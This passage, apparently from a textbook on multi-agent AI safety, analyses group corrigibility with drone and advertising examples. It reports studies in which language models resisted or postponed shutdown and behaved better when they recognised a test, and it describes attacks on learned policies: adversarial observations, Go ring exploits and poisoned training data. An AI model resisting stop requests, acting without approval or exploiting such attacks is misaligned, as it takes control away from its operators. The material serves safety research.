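The value is u₁ if only agent 1 acts, u₂ if only agent 2 acts, and f(u₁, u₂) if both do. If the values add (f = u₁ + u₂), as they do for two drones counting vehicles in separate valleys, the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. This is because the human's choice between four options (neither, only the first, only the second, or both) splits into two independent decisions. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to all of agent 1's options, so it can't change which one agent 1 prefers. This result holds for any number of agents and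 any shape of belief.

Teams usually exist because their members' actions do not simply add up. For these cases, Agrawal and colleagues prove a *marginal contribution principle*. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 prefers to wait exactly when its own contribution,

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂,

passes the test for a single agent. This contribution is the difference reward from the chapter on goals, with "switched off" as the default action. An engineer with a simulator that can replay a mission without one drone could therefore estimate the mean and spread of *z* and compare them with the threshold.

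A small bonus for working together can break corrigibility. Suppose a drone expects its own flight to be worth 0.4, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The threshold for acting without asking is 0.5, so alone it waits. If two drones flying together earn an extra 0.15 because they see the target from two sides, then once its partner has taken off, the drone's own flight adds 0.55 and it follows without asking.

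Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign, and a marketing manager can block either unless its agent bypasses her. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, again with σ = 1 and β = 1. The table gives what agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each combination:

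| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching its campaign, so each is corrigible on its own. But when both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expectation from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Once both have launched, neither gains by going back to waiting, and this is the only equilibrium without random choices. Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

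The margins in the table are tiny, but the marginal contribution principle shows that the example also works for values further below the threshold than 0.48. Suppose each agent expects *m* from its own campaign and −*m* from the other. Agent 1's contribution has a mean of 0.8*m* and a variance of 0.32, so agent 1 acts if *m* is above 0.2. Agent 2's contribution has a mean of 1.2*m* and a variance of 0.72, so agent 2 acts if *m* is above 0.3. Both agents launching is therefore an equilibrium for any *m* above 0.3, although each agent alone would wait unless *m* were above 0.5.

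It is less clear how common such failures are. Agrawal and colleagues call them the norm and report finding them for many other ways of combining values, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper. Their definition also counts an agent as incorrigible if it switches itself off without asking. On one of their two maps of equilibria for the 40/60 split, none of the marked equilibria contains an agent that acts without approval. The agents that stop waiting switch off instead. For a drone over a village, that is much better than acting without approval, provided that "off" means landing safely.

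On the other hand, they may have been too optimistic about tasks that succeed only if both agents act. They expect no failure there, again leaving the proof to the longer version, but their own principle seems to imply one. Suppose a sighting in the wood needs two cameras and is worth 3 points on average, with σ = 1 and β = 1. A drone that flies in alone achieves nothing, so it has no reason not to wait. But if drone 2 flies in without approval, drone 1's contribution is the whole 3 points, far above the threshold of 0.5, so it flies in too. The same is true of drone 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to fly in without approval.

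The model has two other limits. The agents know each other's beliefs but don't revise their own, whereas a real agent might become less confident on learning that its partner expects the opposite. They also choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing tasks so that values are nearly additive, or rewarding agents for waiting. Engineers can also remove the option of acting without approval. If the autopilot blocks entry to the village without a signed permission, drone 3 can't enter without one, whatever it believes about drone 4. The agents may still compete over everything the autopilot allows.

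### Two nations in a cyber crisis

In an earlier manuscript, Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which the agents serve different masters. Two nations run AI systems that respond to cyber threats, and both detect a vulnerability in the world's undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, diplomats coordinate a response. If one acts while the other waits, it secures its own infrastructure first. The pay-offs for system 1 and then system 2 are:

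| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible. If the other is off, waiting pays 5, acting pays 4 and switching off pays 0.

If neither system chooses at random, the game has exactly two Nash equilibria. In the first, both systems wait, and one that acted instead would lower its pay-off from 6 to 4. In the second, both act, and one that waited instead would drop from 3 to 2. In either case, a system that switched off would drop to 0. No other combination is an equilibrium, because a system that is off always gains by doing something else, and if one acts while the other waits, the waiting system can raise its pay-off from 2 to 3 by acting. The second equilibrium makes the pair incorrigible as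 a group.

The equilibrium they reach depends on how likely each system thinks the other is to act. If system 1 assigns probability *r* to system 2 acting, acting is worth 4 − *r* and waiting is worth 6 − 4*r*, so system 1 acts if *r* is above two-thirds. Military planners who assume the worst about an opponent could easily estimate *r* to be higher than that, and two systems built on such assumptions would both act, although both nations would be better off if both waited.

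Agrawal and colleagues noted that this game only illustrates the idea and does not fit their formal model, in which all agents share one human and one true pay-off. The published version replaced it with the advertising example, which fits the model but is harder to repair. In the cyber crisis, a credible promise to wait would be enough, since neither nation gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Agent 1 in the advertising firm does gain by breaking such a promise, so the designer has to change the agents' beliefs, rewards or options.

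### Better supervisors and hostile opponents

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a related game in which two agents each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. The agents are unsure which of two sets of pay-offs applies, and the human picks the better option with probability *p*. The paper uses an even stricter standard, under which the system counts as corrigible only if the sole equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

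When neither agent's best action depends on the other's, a more reliable human makes asking more attractive. But when the agents might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best move depends on the other's, an agent can, for some beliefs, ask less often as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by computing the equilibria and describe it as hard to predict by intuition. Giving the operator better training or a better screen could therefore make a team less inclined to ask, so the assessor should check the team again after such a change.

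Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reports a similarly surprising result from Garber and colleagues, who studied a single agent. When the human and the agent both have incomplete information, telling the human more can weaken the agent's incentive to wait.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider a defender facing an adversary, as in network defence. Only the defender needs to be corrigible, and the human sees the adversary's move before advising the defender. They derive two inequalities that together determine whether the defender should ask the human. Suppose the defender must decide whether to isolate a server, and thinks a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely. Isolating the server is worth 4 in an attack and 0 in a false alarm, while leaving it connected is worth 0 in an attack and 2 in a false alarm. On average, isolating it is worth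 2 and leaving it connected is worth 1. If the human is right with probability p, asking is worth 3p on average, so the defender should ask if the human is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the defender becomes 90 per cent sure of an attack, the human has to be right more than about 95 per cent of the time.

A defender that is unsure which action is better has a reason to ask a human who is always right, however many adversaries it faces. It has no reason to prefer asking a human who guesses at random, and it has a reason not to ask one who always picks the worse option. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders with more possible actions or more opponents to ask less, because the human's advice is then less informative. They also point out that an agent that asks before every action is hardly autonomous.

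### Ranking obedience above the task

Uncertainty is a fragile basis for obedience, so some researchers build obedience into the goals. Nayebi gives an agent five goals in order of importance:

1. Wait for approval. Waiting scores +1, and acting without approval or switching off unasked scores −1.
2. Keep the off switch working. Any change in the predicted chance that it works costs points.
3. Tell the truth. The agent scores +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
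4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task, which is worth between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall so steeply that the lower goals can never outweigh a higher one. The condition for the first goal is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With B = 10, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet all his conditions, provided an irreversible step loses at least half a point on the fourth scale. Acting without approval loses 2 × 73 = 146 points on the first goal. The most it could gain is 84 points on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 20 on the task, or 145 in total. The drone learned to stay on the ground because the penalty for flying over the village was very large. Here, staying off loses as many points as disobeying, so the drone asks instead.

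Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for approval in a single decision, and that small errors in learning the goals cause only a small risk of failure. But the agent also has to ask before every action, so eight drones that each choose an action every five seconds would send the operator 96 requests a minute. Engineers would have to let the drones request approval for larger units, such as a whole route, and the guarantee would then cover the route but not what happens along it.

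The multi-step version of the theorem has a more serious limitation. It requires the safety margin at each step to exceed everything the agent could gain later. This requirement and the ranking of the weights can both hold only if each step of delay cuts a reward's value by more than nine-tenths, so the theorem covers only agents that hardly plan ahead. It doesn't cover the search drones, which discount rewards by 1 per cent per step.

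Nayebi's theorems cover one assistant and any helpers it creates, which inherit its five goals unchanged, but not independent agents that react to one another. Ranking the goals would still fix the problem in the advertising example. An agent's score on the first goal depends only on its own move, so nothing the other agent does can make launching without approval attractive. The ranking would also help in the village, where drone 4 would ask before filling the gap left when drone 3 lands, and the operator could refuse.

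Other team problems would remain. The third goal penalises false messages but not silence, so drone 4 could withhold the report that would have led the operator to stop drone 3 and lose no score for honesty. The second goal protects only the agent's own off switch, so the engineers would have to add the other drones' switches to it. The goals also cannot help once an adversary has rewritten them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

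Another proposal tries to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in however much time it has but chooses at random between a shorter and a longer run, so it has no reason to resist being stopped. Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or press a button to extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while the indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the indifferent agent would average 50.5. A drone trained this way would also have little reason to save its battery.

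In a team, the method removes each drone's interest in its own survival but not in the survival of the others. If the operator stops drone 3, drone 4's own run stays the same length, so the method still allows drone 4 to prefer the history in which drone 3 keeps flying.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature suggests. He restates it as designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He questions the claim that this is difficult when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want should take it into account. This is a fair objection to arguments that assume the agent has been told nothing. But the operator of the drones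 needs them to stop in far more ordinary circumstances, when the request is evidence only that one person disagrees about a flight path, and a drone that is confident in its path may not stop for that reason alone.

### What language models do when told to stop

The games show what an agent with given beliefs has reason to do, but not what existing systems do. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

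Instructions made a large difference. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent with the added instruction to comply even if this interrupted the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

The rival explanation is that the models were confused about what people wanted, since they had a task to finish and no reason to see the shutdown as more than an obstacle to it. According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that resistance in three leading models disappeared when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown. He adds that the task involved no significant harm and that resistance persisted mainly in one model. The results are weak evidence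 that models want to survive but better evidence that a model with a half-finished task may disregard an ambiguous instruction to stop, which is still a concern for operators.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested clearer requests on a larger scale. It cut off recordings of software tasks, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. Each of seven models received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in total. The requests included "Stop now, please", an emergency halt by a human overseer and a warning that the model had nearly used up its computing budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature.

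Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers at work. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, again without the check, they placed an unauthorised stop request in data that the model read during its task, so that stopping was the wrong response. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

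| | Ignored or refused a genuine stop, with signature check | The same, without the check | Obeyed an unauthorised stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
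| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed genuine stops most reliably tended to obey unauthorised ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for its operator but also for almost anyone else, while Qwen ignored every unauthorised stop and nearly half of the genuine ones. A low refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that a model is corrigible, and an assessor should measure both how often it refuses genuine stops and how often it obeys unauthorised ones.

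On the developer recordings, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished repair had not yet been submitted. On Terminal-Bench 2, doubt about the sender was the most common stated reason, at 39 per cent of failures, and putting the task first was the stated reason for another 22 per cent. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason for about half of the failures. These reasons are the models' own explanations, which another model sorted into categories, so they do not establish the cause.

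Only 17 per cent of the failures to stop on SWE-bench and 29 per cent of those on Terminal-Bench 2 were explicit refusals or postponements. In most of the others, the model issued its next command. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these cases, so a monitor has to check whether the agent has actually stopped.

The true rates could be higher in real use, because models that recognise a test may behave better in it. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts very likely to be tests, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The developer recordings scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts from real use. The experiment also began only when the request arrived, so a model that had talked its operator out of sending one would have counted as fully compliant.

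Schlatter and colleagues used maths problems and Biyani and colleagues used software tasks, but both stopped one model at a time. In a team, the chance that at least one agent refuses to stop grows with the number of agents, as does the chance that at least one misses the stop message. If each of eight agents independently ignores 3.6 per cent of stop requests, an order to all eight leaves at least one running about a quarter of the time. At 0.3 per cent, this happens about once in 42 orders.

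These calculations leave out any effect the agents have on one another. Biyani and colleagues cite *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* by Potter and colleagues (2026), a study of models that protect other models from shutdown, but their method does not test for such protection. To test group corrigibility, researchers would have to stop one agent and record what the others do, including whether they take over its task, argue against the stop or withhold information from the operator.

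## Protecting learned policies against false observations and hostile opponents

A drone that accepts every stop command can still act wrongly if someone misleads it. No learned policy can withstand every attack, so engineers first have to decide which attackers it should withstand.

### Writing a threat model

A *threat model* states what an attacker can see, change and afford. For the eight drones, it could start with four things an attacker might change:

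| What the attacker changes | Example | Limits to state |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor input** | False satellite signals shift a drone's position reading | How many drones, how far, for how long |
| **Surroundings** | A decoy vehicle, or netting over the real one | How many objects, and where |
| **Training data** | Pictures of vehicles with the label "no vehicle" | What share of the pictures |
| **Its own behaviour** | The vehicle's crew drives in a way that confuses the drones | What the vehicle can physically do |

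The limits on errors and attacks, such as how many agents they affect, matter as much as their types. A team of eight drones that copes with a 50-metre position error in one drone may fail if all eight have it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents as separate cases.

The engineers also have to state what the attacker knows. Someone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to read its network's weights, or at least run the network on any input. Someone watching from a hillside sees only how the drones fly, but that may be enough. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports attacks on StarCraft teams that need no access to the networks' internals. The engineers also have to state whether the attacker is *fixed*, repeating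 a method that worked before, or *adaptive*, studying the defended team to look for a new one.

A usable threat model might read: "The attacker can shift one drone's position reading by up to 50 metres, has a copy of the policy and can practise against it in a simulator, but cannot alter messages or software." A test against this attacker does not show whether the policy would withstand a stronger one.

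Tampering with training data, or *poisoning*, is especially hard to find by testing. Suppose an attacker adds training pictures in which every vehicle under a blue tarpaulin is labelled "no vehicle". The network may still score as well as one trained on clean data on 10,000 test pictures if none shows a blue tarpaulin. Li and colleagues list such *backdoors*, in which a hidden trigger sets off the bad behaviour, among the threats to a robot's perception, planning and actions. Attackers can also tamper with rewards. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found such tampering highly effective and usually overlooked.

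The engineers could train four of the eight drones on pictures from a second supplier, so that one poisoned source wouldn't affect them all. But each network would then learn from fewer pictures, and an attacker who can reach both suppliers could still affect all eight drones.

### How one false reading spreads

The two drones choosing between the wood and the field earn points only if they go to the same place, so an attack on one drone's readings can do more damage than the same attack on both. Suppose each drone flies to the place with the stronger signs, and both read 0.52 for the wood and 0.48 for the field. If an attacker lowers drone 1's reading for the wood by 0.05, drone 1 flies to the field, drone 2 flies to the wood, and they score nothing. If the attacker lowers both drones' readings for the wood by 0.05, both fly to the field and still score 4 of the possible 10 points.

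*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses false observations to make teammates perceive the same situation differently. In the video game StarCraft, teams win by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy. If each unit picks a different enemy as the weakest, the team spreads its fire.

An error can also spread physically. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) describes warehouse robots that share an aisle. One robot misreads its surroundings and turns into another's path, the second has to wait, and soon the whole team is stuck.

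*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed, with Atari games, that small changes to the input can mislead a single learned policy. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), reported the founding experiment on teams. Their team of five StarCraft units won about 99 per cent of its battles before it was attacked. The attacker had access to one unit's network and could alter that unit's observations, which were 96 numbers between −1 and 1. A learning program first found the wrong actions by the unit that would most reduce the team's reward. The attack then changed the observations just enough to induce those actions. The changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.3 on average. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and it lost every game. The misled unit tended to hide until its teammates were almost beaten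 and then walk towards the enemy.

In a comparison where the unit acted at random, the team won only 3.4 per cent of its games. The team had almost no strength to spare, so nearly any way of disabling one member would have beaten it. The attack was remarkable because it disabled the unit through observations alone. Anyone testing the search drones should therefore compare each attack with the loss of a drone, which might only slow the search for a team of eight.

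A team's resistance to false observations also depends on how it was trained. On the same StarCraft map, *Towards Comprehensive Testing* disturbed the observations of two teams that had won every game without interference. The team trained with QMIX, the method that Lin and colleagues attacked, then won 9 per cent of its games, while the team trained with MAPPO won 66 per cent. The individual agents' networks had the same structure in both teams, so the paper suggests that the difference may have come from the training.

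### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

Many attackers can't alter a drone's sensor data, but they can choose what they do in front of its sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that is enough to defeat a learned policy. In one of its simulated games, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker to a finish line. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3 per cent as many steps.

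The new blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86 per cent of games, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain its wins, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blind runner beat the strange blocker 99 per cent of the time but lost to the normal one in 78 per cent of games, so seeing the opponent helped against the normal blocker and hurt against the strange one. On these figures, a runner limited to one policy for all games would do better blind if more than about 27 per cent of its opponents were strange blockers. However, the researchers did not train another blocker against the blind runner, so the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker that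 adapts to it.

They also retrained the runner. After practice against the strange blocker, it lost to that blocker only about 10 per cent of the time, but it could no longer play well against the normal one. Practice against both reduced this problem, though the normal blocker still won about 10 percentage points more often than before the retraining. They then repeated the attack on each retrained runner, and the new blockers won at least as often as the first strange blocker had. The new blockers had to trip the runner to win, which suggests that the retraining had at least made it harder to confuse.

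These runners were far from perfect, so a more capable policy might have been safer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, but only when KataGo used little or no look-ahead. A fixed rule against early passing stopped this attacker in all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place, and it exploited a second weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring and lets its opponent capture them.

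This attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. A human expert learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped only partly. With ten million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72 per cent).

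KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One had the attacker and defender take turns retraining for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network.

| Defence | Wins for an earlier attacker | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
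|---|---|---|
| **Practice on known ring positions** | 0% | 65% (4,096 search steps) |
| **Nine rounds of retraining** | A few per cent | 81% (512 steps); another attacker won 42% (65,536 steps) |
| **Different type of network** | 2.5% | 78% (65,536 steps) |

Almost all the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences between them and can easily learn the defence, but the program seems to have learned each variation separately.

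The attackers that beat the nine-round defence used at most 26 per cent of the defender's computing power, and the one that won 81 per cent of games used less than 5 per cent. But that attacker won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board* (2024), which describes the same project for general readers, reports that the win rate of the attacker in the first row fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as far. Searching further therefore helps defend against these attacks, but a drone that has to act within seconds has little time to do so.

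Go is in some ways hard to attack, because an attacker can only make legal moves, but KataGo is public, so anyone can practise against it. Secrecy does help, since the ring attacker won only 6 and 4 per cent of games against two other strong programs it had not practised against. Yet people who understood the trick beat those programs too. Keeping the drones' weights secret will slow an attacker down, but it won't remove the weakness.

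### Training for the worst case

The most direct defence is to train a policy π on the worst observations that the threat model allows. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward when the agent sees its true observation *o*. Worst-case training maximizes

min over δ of E[reward when the agent sees o + δ],

where no entry of the disturbance δ may exceed a limit ε. It assumes that real attacks are of this kind and stay within ε.

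In one of the clearest recent results, Ahmed tests attacks on four robots that cross an 8-by-8 grid and all run the same network. Each robot sees a small window of the map in three layers, which show obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. The attacker can change every number in every robot's window by up to 0.2, where 0 means empty and 1 means occupied. The worst attack cut the share of ordinary robots that reached their goals from 95.8 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

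Ahmed's first method trains the robots on attacked observations and penalises sharp changes in the policy. The main penalty is

max over δ of KL(π(o), π(o + δ)),

which is large if a small disturbance can greatly change the probabilities of the robot's actions. This raised success under the worst attack to 59.2 per cent.

But a low penalty does not guarantee the right action. Suppose a robot gives "north" a probability of 55 per cent and "east" 45 per cent, and a disturbance swaps the two. The KL value is only 0.02, yet a robot that always takes the more probable action now goes east. The second method therefore also rewards the policy for keeping one action clearly more probable than the others when random noise disturbs its observation. Success under the worst attack rose to 77.5 per cent. Success without an attack was 95.0 per cent, less than one percentage point lower than without the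 protection. Averaged over all 21 attack settings, the second method gained only 2.4 points on the first, so it helps mainly in the worst cases.

Ahmed's strongest attacks adapt to the defended network, but each tries only to change a robot's action at that moment, not to do the team the most harm. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a simple attack of this sort left the team winning about 29 per cent of its games, while the attack aimed at the team's reward left it winning none. An attacker who plans ahead might therefore push Ahmed's robots well below 77.5 per cent. The defence may also reduce normal performance more in drones with cameras. A power line changes only a few pixels in an image, and a drone that has learned to disregard small changes might fly into it.

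A related technique, *randomised smoothing*, gives a mathematical guarantee. The drone adds random noise to its observation many times, checks which action its policy picks each time, and takes the most frequent one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the policy picks that action with probability *p*, no disturbance smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the choice. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, R is 0.47. An attacker who changes all 75 numbers in a three-layer, 5-by-5 window by 0.2 produces a disturbance of 1.73, far outside the guarantee. Ahmed uses R only as a check on how smooth the policy is, since the robots in the tests act without smoothing.

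For hostile opponents, the counterpart of worst-case training is practice against a varied population. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how easy a policy is to exploit by freezing it and training an opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. Policies that had learned against populations of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. The test can't rule out weaknesses, because a different opponent might find one that this opponent missed. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding opponents took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

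In a cooperative team, a training partner rewarded for lowering drone 1's score can fly to the wood whenever drone 1 goes to the field. Drone 1 can't learn anything useful from such a partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this behaviour *self-sabotage* and reports a training method that prevents it across several forms of adversarial training.

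Training against one attack sometimes protects against others. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), a team trained with a treacherous member also withstood disturbed observations, which it had not encountered in training. The Go results suggest that such protection may not be reliable when the attacker adapts.

### Noticing that something is wrong

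An *anomaly detector* learns what normal observations look like and raises an alarm at anything else. This assumes that attacks look unusual and that the engineers have recorded enough normal flights. The detector doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't reduce performance unless it raises a false alarm. If each of the eight drones checks its observations every five seconds during a 30-minute search, the team makes 2,880 checks, and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about three false alarms per mission. If a drone hovers at every alarm, an attacker can also stop it by setting off the detector.

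Gleave and colleagues found a possible basis for such a detector. They recorded the activity inside the runner's network during games with a normal blocker and built a statistical model of it. The strange blocker caused activity that was very unlikely under this model. But in a sumo-wrestling game, unfamiliar normal opponents caused activity as unlikely as an opponent that moved at random did, so a detector based on this model would have raised false alarms about them. The researchers used the model to explain the attack and did not test it as a defence.

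An adaptive attacker will also try to stay below the alarm threshold. A drone that flies at 15 m/s can reject a position reading that jumps 50 metres in a second. If the false signal drifts by one metre per second instead, it reaches the same error in 50 seconds without a jump. Comparing the reading with landmarks in the camera image would catch the drift, but only where there are landmarks that the attacker hasn't altered.

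### Attacks timed to a handover

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that the most dangerous manipulation may be too small for any of these defences to detect. Engineers expect a distributed team to absorb errors, which is reasonable when the errors are random, because one drone's bad reading has little to do with another's and the mistakes tend to average out. It is not reasonable when an intelligent attacker chooses the errors.

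A distributed team works because its members make compatible assumptions about who is doing what. They update these assumptions when they replan, change roles or hand over a task, using whatever information they have. A slightly false reading at that point can make two agents' assumptions incompatible, and the team can break down without any component visibly failing, because each reading is plausible and each agent follows its policy correctly. If the agents also learn during the mission, they may learn from the resulting confusion and make it permanent.

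Suppose drone 3 is low on battery and has to turn back at the edge of a cell, where drone 4 will take over. A false signal makes drone 3's position appear 40 metres further forward than it is. Away from the edge, the error does no harm, because the drone still flies over those 40 metres with its camera running. At the handover, drone 3 turns back 40 metres early, and drone 4 starts at the edge. Neither drone photographs the strip in between, but the operator's map shows complete coverage.

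A ten-second error at a random moment in a 30-minute search coincides with that handover about once in 180 missions. An attacker who can predict the handover succeeds every time, so tests that use only random errors could easily miss the problem.

Imani and Lan's argument is conceptual, with no experiment or estimate of how often such attacks would work. The attacker also has to predict the handover, which may be difficult without a copy of the drones' software. Whether "no component fails" is true depends on how failure is defined, because many engineers would count a position reading that is 40 metres off as a sensor fault, even if the error is too small to set off an alarm.

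In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed options from agents that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. In a small poker game with 50 states, choosing which options to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random. In one with 5,531 states, it was 4.8 times as effective, and the agents did not recover with further training. Tests that remove options at random may therefore underestimate the harm a deliberate attack can do, especially in more complex tasks.

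Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the claim about coordination more closely. They repeatedly split a team into two groups, hide from one group the observations that reveal most about the other, and alter actions so that the groups no longer respond to each other. Teams trained this way handled a range of attacks and missing members better than teams trained with earlier methods. Lee and colleagues also describe earlier attacks trained to strike at critical moments, and others that target one agent after another. Their own attack targets agents' ability to observe and influence each other, not the moment of a handover.

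The engineers could easily test this directly in a simulator by introducing the same ten-second error at random moments in 1,000 searches and at handovers in another 1,000, then comparing how often the drones miss the vehicle. Imani and Lan want assurance to cover conditions on the whole team, and one that the engineers could check in each run is that every part of the map appears in a photograph. If the gap appears, drone 4 could start before the agreed edge by 50 metres, the largest error in the threat model. This would add a fifth of a cell to the search at each handover, and an attacker would need a larger error to open a gap.

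## Keeping the team working when a member lies or is captured

Authentication keeps strangers out of the drones' radio traffic, but it doesn't help if an adversary brings down drone 5, rewrites its software and lets it rejoin the search. Drone 5 still has its key, so the other drones accept its messages. It can report its sector clear while it hovers above the vehicle, or send drones 4 and 6 conflicting reports. Computer scientists call such a member *Byzantine*, after a thought experiment in which some of the generals besieging a city are traitors. The term covers any behaviour, so a defence against Byzantine agents doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will try.

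LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, distinguish this from a weaker threat, the *malicious* agent, which may lie but sends the same lie to all its neighbours. Radio broadcasts limit a lying drone to this weaker threat, because every drone in range receives the same message. A drone that messages each teammate separately can send each one a different lie.

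### How many liars a team can survive

Three drones cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may be lying. Suppose drone 1 has to announce whether the team will search the wood or the field. It tells drone 2 "wood" and drone 3 "field", and the other two then tell each other what they heard. Drone 3 now has "field" from drone 1 and drone 2's claim that drone 1 said "wood". It would have received the same two messages if drone 1 had been honest and drone 2 had lied, so it can't work out which of them to believe.

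The classical result, from the early 1980s, extends this to larger teams. Without signatures, a team of n members can guarantee agreement despite F Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3F + 1.

Eight drones can therefore tolerate two liars, which takes seven members, but not three, which takes ten.

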